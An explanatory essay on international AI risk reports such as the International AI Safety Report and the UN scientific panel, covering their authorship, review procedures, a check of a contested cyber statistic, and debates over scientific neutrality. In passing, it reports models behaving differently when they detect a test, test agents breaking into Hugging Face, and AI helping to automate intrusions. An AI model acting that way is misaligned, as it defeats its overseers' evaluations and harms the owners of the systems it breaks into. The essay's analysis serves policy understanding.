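# International expert reports on AI risk: what they can tell non-technical policymakers, and where their role ends

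## What these reports are and who writes them

International expert reports on AI risk review what advanced AI can do, what harm it could cause and what might reduce that harm. Panels of scientists write them at the request of governments. Two series matter most. The first, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. The second comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts under the United Nations. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate.

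Both panels write for people such as a minister deciding whether companies must test a new model before selling it, or a legislator voting on a regulator's budget. Few of them can judge a model's abilities themselves. They also can't simply ask the people who know most, because many of those people work for the companies that build and sell the models. The second International AI Safety Report says developers "have incentives to keep important information proprietary" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Announcing the UN Panel's first report, the United Nations (2026) described governments as making consequential decisions "under great uncertainty", on evidence that changes fast and points in different directions.

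Timing makes this worse, because evidence about harm takes longer to gather than a company takes to release its next model. An official who acts early may lock in a rule that does not work, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and say their work aims to help policymakers through it.

These reports cover general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, unlike a program that only reads X-rays or only recommends films. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) lists writing, coding, translating and generating images as examples. Besides chatbots, Bengio and colleagues include some robotics systems, and models that predict the structure of many classes of biological molecule, because researchers can adapt those molecular models to a range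 of other jobs.

Within that field, the 2026 edition is limited to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of what the systems can do. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. An official working on one of those topics has to use the 2025 edition or turn to the UN Panel, whose remit includes the opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI.

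### What a scientific assessment is

A scientific assessment is a review of existing research that a panel of experts writes for people who have to make decisions. The panel's members read what others have found, judge how far to trust it, and explain where specialists agree and where they don't.

A laboratory that measures how much a chatbot helps a novice plan a cyberattack is doing original research. An assessment panel then weighs that result against all the others, and may well conclude that nobody knows yet. The line between the two is a little blurred in practice. The 2026 edition uses capability forecasts that its writers developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios they developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and Bengio's foreword describes both as drawing on new research.

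An assessment panel is also different from a government's in-house testing body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff examine AI models directly. Such a body can observe things that a panel reading published work cannot. But it answers to one government, and it need not publish everything it learns. (Somewhat confusingly, the same institute provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, provides the rest.)

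Commissions that recommend laws or new institutions are a separate category. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which sat from 2023 to 2024, was roughly of this type. It proposed, among other things, that the UN create a scientific panel. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes the advisory body as policy-oriented and the UN Panel as "non-prescriptive". The International AI Safety Report is under the same restriction as the Panel, so its writers summarise evidence but do not recommend policy.

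Expert panels outside government can set their own remit. Stanford University convenes one, called AI100, every five years. Its third report, by a group led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University, came out on 10 November 2026. The panel reviewed evidence on jobs, fraud and chatbots, much as the governments' panels do. It also called for societies to treat the direction of AI as a collective decision, which Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) calls the report's most political recommendation.

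### Chronology

At Bletchley Park, 30 nations agreed to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver the report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). His team published an interim version in May 2024 and presented it at the next summit, in Seoul. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The early documents use an older name, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI.

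In October 2025 the team issued the first "key update", a short report between full editions. Its authors explained in an opinion piece, quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that a yearly publication could not keep up with developments in AI. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced another update on 25 November, in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The second full edition, about 220 pages long, came out on 3 February 2026. According to the same office's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the report's findings would inform the AI Impact Summit in India later that month.

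The UN Panel is newer. The General Assembly created it by a consensus resolution on 26 August 2025. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 for three-year terms, by a vote of 117 to two. The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and presented it the following week in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all countries.

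Since then the Panel has issued its first thematic brief, on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The brief responds to an incident in which agents that OpenAI had been testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It appeared on 21 September, about two months after the incident became public, and dpa-AFX covered it in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

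The UN Panel plans its next annual report, the first comprehensive one, for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government announced the dates during the July meeting, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* gives the summit's motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

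The Chair's office appears not to have announced a third International AI Safety Report, so it is unclear whether one will be ready for Geneva. In 2025 the UK government promised to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term home for the series. It confirmed Bengio as Chair only for that year, though he stayed on for the 2026 edition. Each full edition so far has come out within weeks of a summit, so a release in spring 2027 would fit the pattern, but that is a guess.

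### How the 2026 report came about

The 2026 report's contributors' list shows 33 people writing under Bengio: two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Of these 33, 14 list a university as their affiliation, and most of the rest list research institutes or think tanks such as Epoch AI and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. None lists a large AI company as an employer. The "over 100 experts" the organisers often cite include advisers and governments' nominees, and about a third of that number did the writing.

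Specialists from outside the team read early drafts. The writers then combined the parts into one draft and sent it to a wider set of reviewers, including the Expert Advisory Panel. For 2026, the panel's members were nominated by 29 countries, including China, India and the UK but not the United States, and by the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The nominees vary in how close they are to government. The UK government's July 2025 notice on *International AI Safety Report* panel members lists Canada's Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer, for Canada and a professor at the University of São Paulo for Brazil. According to the notice, members are also meant to promote the findings in their own countries after publication. Bengio and colleagues write that the panel gave only technical feedback on the draft.

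The same draft went to 24 senior advisers, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, so firms whose products the report assesses can read it and object before it is published, but they have no vote on it. Among the civil society reviewers, SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute each have someone on the writing team, so they are not fully external. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes the process different from a journal's review by anonymous referees.

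When reviewers and writers disagree, the Chair decides. That is the rule in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the principles and procedures that it published three months after Bletchley Park. They give the Chair the final say on the scope of the report, on who writes it, and on the content down to the wording. The procedure for a dispute runs as follows:

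1. The Expert Advisory Panel meets at least twice while the writers are drafting, and the Chair and secretariat try to bring its members to a consensus.
2. If they fail, the Chair rules on the substance.
3. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

A nominee can therefore put a dissent on record but cannot block a sentence.

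The government wrote those procedures for the first report and intended to revise them before any later one, but no revised text seems to be public. The UK government's notice on the panel, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still described the same treatment of dissent when officials updated it in July 2025, with the second edition already in preparation, so the practice probably carried over. Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 arrangement slightly differently, writing that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content and that the Chair, Bengio, has "ultimate responsibility" for it. Neither phrase settles who decides if the Chair and a chapter lead disagree, though the second suggests the Chair does. A disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any single contributor or any government that supported it.

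### The IPCC and the UN Panel

People usually compare these panels with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the Environment Programme, founded in 1988. The IPCC does no research of its own either. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to review the literature on climate change, and every six or seven years they complete a large assessment in several volumes. Government delegates then go line by line through the summary for policymakers, the short version for officials and politicians, and approve it by consensus. The procedure is slow and prone to haggling over wording, but governments find it awkward to dismiss a text they have approved.

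The UK government said its 2024 principles were inspired by IPCC practice, and Bengio has also named the IPCC as an inspiration. But the International AI Safety Report has no equivalent of the IPCC's line-by-line approval.

The UN Panel's reports do not need approval from a political body either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a political Advisory Council that could amend the wording of a report by a two-thirds majority and would approve the final version, in order "to encourage political buy-in". The UN instead gave states a say in who sits on the Panel. An open call in autumn 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General picked 40 names, with no more than two from any nationality, and put them to the General Assembly. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose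 their interests. A UN office runs the secretariat, but according to the United Nations it does not direct the scientific work, and the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, treats it as an open question whether this arrangement strikes the right balance between independence and political legitimacy.

Company staff have a larger role in the United Nations panel than in the International AI Safety Report. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce among the 40 full members of the panel, which writes the assessment.

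The two bodies also share people and draw on much of the same published research. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN Panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. An official who finds the same conclusion in both reports has good reason to take it seriously, but should not assume that two groups of experts reached it independently.

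## What a reader without technical training can take from a report

Few officials will read all 220 pages of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so Bengio and colleagues included summaries. The report opens with one page on what has changed since the previous edition and a three-page executive summary. A separate extended summary for policymakers covers the same material. The section on each risk starts with a few bullet points in a box headed "Key information" and ends with short passages on missing evidence and "challenges for policymakers". A glossary at the back explains technical terms.

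With these aids, a lay reader can use words the way specialists do, tell strong claims from weak ones, check what companies and lobbyists say, and ask experts better questions.

### Four uses for a lay reader

A report also gives readers a shared vocabulary, which matters because a law can fail over a definition. Suppose a legislator wants to exempt "open source" AI models from a new rule. The glossary distinguishes these from "open-weight" models, whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download. An open source model also comes with things like its source code and training data, on terms that let anyone use and modify it. Bengio and colleagues add that experts still disagree about which parts a developer has to release. A drafter who doesn't know this may exempt far more or far fewer models than intended.

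"Systemic risk" can also confuse readers because its meaning varies between documents. In the report it means harm from the wide use of AI across society, such as job losses, while in the European Union's AI Act it means risk from the high-impact capabilities of the models themselves. An official from Brussels and one from Ottawa could discuss systemic risk without noticing that they meant different things.

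The second use is ranking claims by how well the evidence supports them. The reader has to infer this ranking from the wording, although people interpret words such as "likely" differently. In the section on cyberattacks, the writers see "strong evidence" that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations, but they are uncertain whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they knew of no real-world attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish without human help. According to a table in the same section that sorts threats by type, AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfake fraud, while its contribution to the theft of data and passwords looks limited.

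That ranking depends on the writers' judgement. In public health, a formal system called GRADE scores evidence before it counts towards policy. Bommasani (2025) writes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI has no system as settled. He notes that the International AI Safety Report does not require its sources to have passed peer review. The writers choose them for their originality, their impact and how openly they describe their methods and limitations. Bommasani still considers the first edition the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, though he belonged to its writing group. He also warns against mistaking it for a scientific consensus, because its writers gather evidence and record existing agreement but have no process for bringing the wider field to agree.

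A legislator can also use the report to check a lobbyist's claim. One study found that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures in virology. That result doesn't show how useful the model is to medicine, as a company might claim, or prove that anyone can now make a virus, as a campaigner might. Bengio and colleagues explain that knowing the answers is only part of making a weapon, and that studies of how much AI helps people with the practical work have had mixed results. Earlier studies mostly found little or no effect. A more recent one found substantial help on stand-in tasks, but Bengio and colleagues want larger studies to confirm it.

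The references also help, because they mark work from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft with an asterisk. In one asterisked source, from November 2025, Anthropic claims that hackers used its own AI models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion. The report's main text attributes this figure to "one AI developer" and does not present it as an established fact.

This check is limited, though, because most of what is known about attackers' use of AI comes from the companies whose products the attackers use or from firms that sell protection against them. A reader is often checking one company's claim against another's.

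The fourth use, better questions, comes mostly from the passages on missing evidence. Say an adviser tells a minister that a new model is dangerous, or harmless, because of its score on a hacking test. After reading the cyberattack section, the minister could ask:

- Could the model have seen the test problems during training? If so, the score may be too high.
- Did the testers give it the tools and instructions that a determined attacker would? If not, the score may be too low.
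- Could it read the target program's source code, which real attackers often can't?
- Did it carry out a whole attack, or only one step?

The minister does not need to know the answers, but should notice if the adviser doesn't know them either.

The "challenges for policymakers" passages are less useful to a reader without technical training. The one on cyberattacks explains that broad restrictions on what AI systems may do could slow defenders as well as attackers, so policymakers must strike a balance. An official probably suspected that already. The writers aren't allowed to recommend policy, so they can describe a trade-off but can't say which side to favour.

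### One number, followed to its source

All this depends on the short versions accurately reflecting the full report. The only number in the executive summary's paragraph on cyberattacks comes from a competition in which an AI agent "identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software". Most readers would take this to mean that an AI agent will find about three-quarters of the flaws an attacker could exploit in a program that people actually use.

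The key information box at the head of the cyberattack section repeats the 77% figure and adds that the result put the agent "in the top 5% of over 400 (mostly human) teams". Two pages later, the body text gives a third version, which names the contest as the AI Cyber Challenge and describes the 77% as a share of vulnerabilities "introduced by the competition organisers".

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran that contest from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair software flaws without human help. The body text cites DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which announced the results of the final. Seven teams' systems together found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted, or 77% of the 70 that the organisers first said they had planted. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber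 Challenge*, the slides that the programme's manager showed at the award ceremony, lists that percentage under "aggregate results".

So the 77% is the combined result of seven systems. The body text also cites *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Fleischer and colleagues, 2025), which describes the winning team's system, and this may be how seven systems came to be described as one. The winner very probably did not find all 54 flaws alone. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews the competition's records and reports that the winning system failed on every challenge drawn from one program, Apache POI, which held seven of the planted flaws.

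The total of 70 was also wrong. DARPA later recounted the planted flaws, got 63, and corrected the share to 86%. The correction is undated, so it may have appeared after the report was written.

The ranking in the box can't come from this contest, because only 42 teams entered the semifinal and every competitor in the final was a machine. It matches a different event, which Petrov and Volkov (2025) ran in March 2025 with the training company Hack The Box and describe in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. In that event, 403 teams registered, nearly all of them human, and the best AI agent came 20th. Bengio and colleagues cite this study elsewhere in the section, so whoever wrote the box probably merged the two results.

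In that second event, teams were given 20 puzzles in code-breaking and in working out what a program does. None involved finding flaws in real software. The organisers chose puzzles that an AI agent could attempt on its own computer, at a difficulty where they expected their own agent to solve about half. More than half of the registered teams solved nothing. Among the teams that solved at least one puzzle, the best agent was in the top 13%. It did worse in a larger contest later that month, where it solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th among more than 8,000 teams.

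| Where the figure appears | Who found the flaws | Which flaws | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | One AI agent | Those "present in real software" | 77% |
| Key information box | One AI agent, in the top 5% of over 400 teams | Those in real software | 77% |
| Body of the section | One AI system | Those the organisers planted | 77% |
| DARPA, after its correction | Seven systems combined | Those the organisers planted | 86% (54 of 63) |

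The difference between planted flaws and flaws "present in real software" matters most. The contest used real programs, including curl, which moves data across the internet, and Wireshark, which engineers use to inspect network traffic. But the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelled on old ones, so that the AI models could not simply reproduce answers from their training data. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a real program contains, so no contest could measure what share of them a system finds. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. That result is arguably more informative for an official worried about real software, but it can't be turned into a percentage.

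Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were to find by using a fuzzer, a long-established kind of tool that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. An off-the-shelf fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, with the advantage of being directed to the parts of each program to attack. The organisers had deliberately made the flaws in some programs easy to find because they wanted to test repairs. The competitors' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit most of that gain to language models. But all seven systems also ran fuzzers, and in at least one of them the language models had only a supporting role in the search, so it is generous to call such a mixture "an AI agent".

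DARPA meant the contest to help defenders. Repairing a flaw earned three to six points, while finding one earned only one or two, and the systems repaired 43 of the planted flaws. The executive summary cites the 77% under "malicious use" but omits the repairs. Readers do learn from the same paragraph that it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, but mentioning the repairs would have helped them see why.

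The comparison shows that the sentence in the executive summary is incorrect. A correct version would have been only one word longer, so lack of space does not explain the error: "In one competition, seven AI systems together found 86% of the flaws planted in real software." The broader claim just before it, that AI systems can discover software vulnerabilities, has good support from the 18 unplanted flaws and from a serious flaw that Google's Big Sleep agent found in a widely used database engine.

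One inaccurate sentence is weak evidence about the accuracy of the other 220 pages. But an official who wants to quote a number from the executive summary in a speech should first read the body of the relevant section. Reading only the box is not enough, because in this case it was the least accurate of the three versions.

### How policymakers respond to evidence

An accurate summary may still have little effect on a reader who is busy or already has a view. Nobody appears to have run an experiment on how officials read the International AI Safety Report, but four relevant studies have tested how real policymakers respond to other kinds of evidence.

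Only one of the four concerned AI. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI policy think tank to email 7,355 legislators across the 50 US states. Some received expert information about AI, some received a story, and a control group received a more general message. They then tracked who engaged with the material, for instance by clicking a link. Legislators engaged with the expert information and the stories about equally, and more than with the control message.

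A scientific panel can get legislators' attention with expert material on a technical subject, but a lobbyist with a good anecdote can get just as much. The study measured interest through clicks, which don't show whether the legislators understood the material or voted differently because of it.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments, involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, on whether research findings change mayors' beliefs and policies. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of research, valued studies with larger samples more, and changed their beliefs when they saw the results. In another, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

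This is the most encouraging of the four results, but also the hardest to apply to AI risk reports. A reminder letter is cheap, and a mayor can order one without passing a law. The research focused on that one action and showed that it worked. The International AI Safety Report covers many risks, often lacks clear evidence of how well a remedy works, and by design recommends none. Perhaps the closest equivalent would be a short briefing on a single well-tested safeguard, given in person to the official who could require it.

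The other two studies concern mistakes people make when using evidence. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How do policymakers update their beliefs?*, ran experiments with officials and development workers at workshops held by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants estimated how effective an aid programme was, saw results from studies, and then estimated again. They changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad. They also paid too little attention to how precise a result was, so an imprecise result could sway them almost as much as a precise one.

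Both habits could do damage with a report on AI risk. Much of its content is bad news, at least for a minister who has promised growth from AI. Its writers also take care to state how uncertain each finding is, and Vivalt and Coville's participants tended to neglect that kind of information. The 77% figure illustrates the danger, because a bare percentage is easy to remember but doesn't show how much evidence supports it. However, the participants were judging numerical estimates of a programme's effect, while much of the evidence on AI comes in words. Readers might treat a plain "we do not know" with more care than a wide margin of error.

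In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) showed 954 Danish politicians figures on how satisfied users were with two providers of a service, and asked which provider did better. The task required only simple arithmetic, but when the labels revealed that one provider was public and the other private, many politicians misread the figures in favour of the side they already preferred. More evidence strengthened this bias, although the researchers had expected it to correct the misreadings.

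A 220-page report contains so much evidence that a politician who wants support for a fixed opinion will find a passage that seems to provide it. There is reason to hope for better with AI because many legislators don't yet have firm views on questions such as how to test models before release. The Danish politicians, by contrast, were judging a question that had divided left and right for decades. If AI safety becomes a similar party issue, this advantage will shrink, and longer reports won't restore it.

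### Who reads the full report

Even well-written summaries can't tell each reader how the evidence applies to their own decision. Bommasani doubts that the plain-language abstracts introduced by NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, do much for policy. He argues that today's language models could produce something similar on demand, and that a generic summary can't replace a brief that fits the evidence to a particular decision. The summaries of the International AI Safety Report are much better, but the team wrote them for some thirty governments, so someone still has to work out what the chapter on open-weight models means for one ministry's purchasing rules.

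That is a job for staff inside the government or parliament, and it doesn't always require a laboratory or a doctorate in computing. To check the 77% figure, someone had to follow a reference to a public web page and read the editor's note at the bottom. But that person needed a free afternoon, enough background to know that a "synthetic" vulnerability is a planted one, and the confidence to doubt a sentence that more than 100 experts had backed.

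Some legislatures have had their own science and technology advisers for decades. Britain's Parliament has had an office of science and technology since 1989, and Germany's parliament has had an office of technology assessment since 1990. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 but stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office now does part of that work, and created a dedicated science and technology team in 2019.

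Expertise in testing AI models is rarer. Nine countries and the European Union founded an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and Kenya was the only member from Africa. Of the 29 countries that nominated someone to advise on the 2026 report, eight were founding members of the network. Membership is a crude measure of expertise, since Germany is not short of experts and was not a founding member in its own right. India has since announced its own institute, but in a foreword to the 2026 report, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety in the Global South to "institutional readiness". Governments with few specialists have the most to gain from an international report but are the least able to catch a mistake in its summary.

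## Where scientific assessment ends and the decision to act begins

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe what might go wrong and which safeguards exist, but they give no instructions and leave readers to decide whether to regulate. The UN Panel works under the same rule, which rests on an argument about what science can and can't do. Philosophers have disputed parts of that argument since the 1950s.

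### The argument for recommending nothing

A policy-neutral report is relevant to policy decisions but recommends none of them. The argument for writing one has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists can establish facts and estimate probabilities without relying on moral or political values.
2. Facts and probabilities don't settle what to do, because a decision also depends on values.
3. Scientific training gives nobody special authority over values.
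4. A scientific report should therefore present the facts and recommend nothing.

The first premise rests on what philosophers call the value-free ideal. As Dressel puts it in *Inductive risk*, scientists should, as far as they can, keep moral and political judgements out of properly scientific choices. They may still prefer a simpler theory or a more accurate one. In interviews reported in *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, climate scientists who have written for the IPCC supported the ideal, although some of their views about scientists' moral responsibilities were hard to reconcile with it.

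Decisions about AI risk depend on values as well as evidence. Two ministers might agree that a new AI model has a one in ten chance of helping terrorists and still disagree about delaying its release, because one cares more about preventing an attack and the other about the medical research the model could speed up. Few people would give scientists the final say in that dispute, since voters cannot remove them as they can ministers.

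Neutrality also lets people who disagree about policy write a report together. The 2026 writing group includes both Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises an article that Bommasani co-wrote about how much evidence regulators should require. If the group had needed to agree on recommendations, one of them would probably not have taken part.

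The argument is weaker where it claims that scientists can establish facts without relying on values, and where it concludes from its premises that they should recommend nothing at all.

### How much evidence is enough

No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more confidence before accepting that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because we make the moral judgement that a patient's death is worse than a broken buckle.

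In the executive summary of the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that current systems "lack the capabilities" to operate permanently outside anyone's control. They also warn that models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. They had to judge whether their evidence was good enough for an unqualified statement despite their doubts about the tests. If they were wrong, officials may relax too soon. If they had written something more alarming about systems that are in fact harmless, officials might have spent money on a danger that didn't exist. They can't determine from the data alone which of these mistakes is worse.

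AI companies faced a similar choice in 2025. Several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. With the same test results, a company that required proof of danger before acting could have released its model without the safeguards.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, uses studies of the toxic chemical dioxin to argue that scientists should consider the social consequences of such errors. In any given experiment, reducing false alarms means missing more dangers, and only a better experiment can reduce both. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a contest that tested how well machine learning can predict people's lives. Governments may forgo better policies if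 researchers wrongly conclude that it can't, or waste money on systems that fail the people they should help if researchers wrongly conclude that it can.

Douglas also points out that scientists take such risks long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method or decide how to classify ambiguous data. Ministers rarely see those choices and can't correct for them.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can state a probability and let politicians decide whether it is high enough. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and must have judged the evidence for that figure sufficient. Douglas concludes in *Values in Science* that stating probabilities may reduce the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

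Careful hedging reduces it further, and some defenders of the value-free ideal cite the IPCC's hedged findings as proof that the ideal is workable. But a panel that puts a risk between 1% and 60% avoids error mostly by telling the minister very little. Some critics argue that scientists have a duty to offer their best judgement when the public needs it. Steele accepts in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but still defends his conclusion for government advisers, who can't avoid value judgements in practice.

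Much of the field now seems to side with Rudner. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes an assessment that the debate "has largely come to a close", at least in that more philosophers of science now accept that values are part of scientific inquiry. In Douglas's account, values can affect how much evidence a scientist asks for but can't serve as evidence, so scientists still can't believe whatever suits them.

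A panel can therefore be neutral about which policy to adopt, but its findings still involve judgement about which errors matter most. Rudner proposed that scientists state such judgements openly. In an AI report this might take one sentence per chapter, such as a statement that the writers would rather raise a false alarm about biological weapons than miss a danger.

### Choosing what to cover

Rudner's opponents already agreed that choosing research topics involves values, but they saw that choice as made before the science begins, so Rudner did not base his argument on it. For the reader of an assessment, the choice of topics may matter more than any decision about standards of evidence.

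The clearest example is the 2026 edition's restriction to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) had separate risk sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global AI divide. Biased decisions and privacy violations were among the first harms it mentioned. None of these six topics has its own section in the 2026 chapter on risks, which now has a section on human autonomy.

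Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for the narrower scope: rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and other bodies, including the UN Panel, cover the broader concerns. These are sensible reasons, but they are not scientific findings. The governments' declaration at Bletchley Park mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy as well as frontier risks, so a broader report would also have fitted the original mandate. Bengio writes in his foreword that the change followed "extensive consultation", but does not say who his team consulted.

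The word "emerging" doesn't by itself determine the list of topics. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence of harm from AI-generated media as robust, and making a fake intimate image probably doesn't require the most capable system available. The writers kept that topic but dropped bias, although Casper and colleagues describe subtle forms that persist in language models after developers have trained out the obvious ones. The writers may have had good reasons for treating the two topics differently, but a reader can't infer those reasons from the definition.

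Definitions involve similar choices. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that social and political values should influence how people define artificial general intelligence, because a definition favours some tasks and goals over others and may have large social effects.

A narrower report can go deeper, and other reports cover the topics it omits. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the seven areas in the UN Panel's preliminary report include environmental effects and human rights. But a minister who reads only the International AI Safety Report may mistake a missing topic for a minor one. A government deciding what to regulate first should know that the report's writers chose which risks to cover and did not rank every harm AI can cause.

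### Options without a recommendation

Even if experts have no special authority over values, they can still describe several policies a government could adopt, say what each would probably achieve and cost, and leave the choice to others.

Roger Pielke Jr., who studies the use of science in politics, uses the term "honest broker" for an expert who sets out policy options without recommending one. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he compares the role to a travel website that shows customers where they could go without telling them where they should. He distinguishes it from three others. A "pure scientist" stays out of policy altogether, and a "science arbiter" supplies accurate facts without discussing options. An "issue advocate" uses science to promote a particular policy and so narrows the choice. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, published by 4S, a scholarly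 society for the social study of science, says honest brokers are more often organisations than individuals. An international panel therefore seems well suited to the role.

The 2026 report falls somewhere between arbiter and broker. A long table of technical safeguards lists the strengths and weaknesses of each. Content filters, for example, are very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Bengio and colleagues say less about how well laws work. They describe new requirements in the European Union, South Korea and California, but say it is too early to assess the effects in detail.

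Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that a panel could go further by identifying the relevant social goals as separate premises, without endorsing them, and working out a policy package for each. For AI, one package might suit a government that prioritizes rapid adoption in hospitals and schools, and another might suit a government that most wants to avoid a rare catastrophe. The panel would recommend neither. This would take considerable work, though, and thirty governments would probably argue over which packages to include.

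Describing options risks becoming what Pielke calls stealth issue advocacy, in which scientists promote a policy while presenting themselves as neutral. He has accused the IPCC of this, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology. The 2026 International AI Safety Report's treatment of layered safeguards shows how close describing an option can come to promoting it.

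Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, and watch for suspicious accounts. Engineers call this layering "defence-in-depth". If two filters each miss one attack in ten, together they miss one in a hundred when their failures are independent, and more when the same trick defeats both.

Bengio and colleagues write that layering safeguards makes systems more robust and "may be needed" to prevent certain harms. This is a technical finding, and they don't say that any law should require layering or who should pay for it. Some press coverage of the launch was therefore, strictly speaking, mistaken in presenting the finding as a recommendation to stack safety measures. They also mention that stronger safeguards may make a system less useful.

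Still, the mistake is understandable. The executive summary presents the advantages under the heading "Layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management", but the possible loss of usefulness appears much later, in the section on safeguards. Most readers want robust risk management, so they will take the heading as advice. Putting the main drawback next to the benefit would have made the finding harder to misread. The UN Panel was similarly misread in September, when a dpa-AFX headline described it as calling for stronger safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face.

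### The evidence dilemma

A government that has chosen a policy must still decide when to adopt it. This is the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues mention the dangers of both acting too early and waiting too long.

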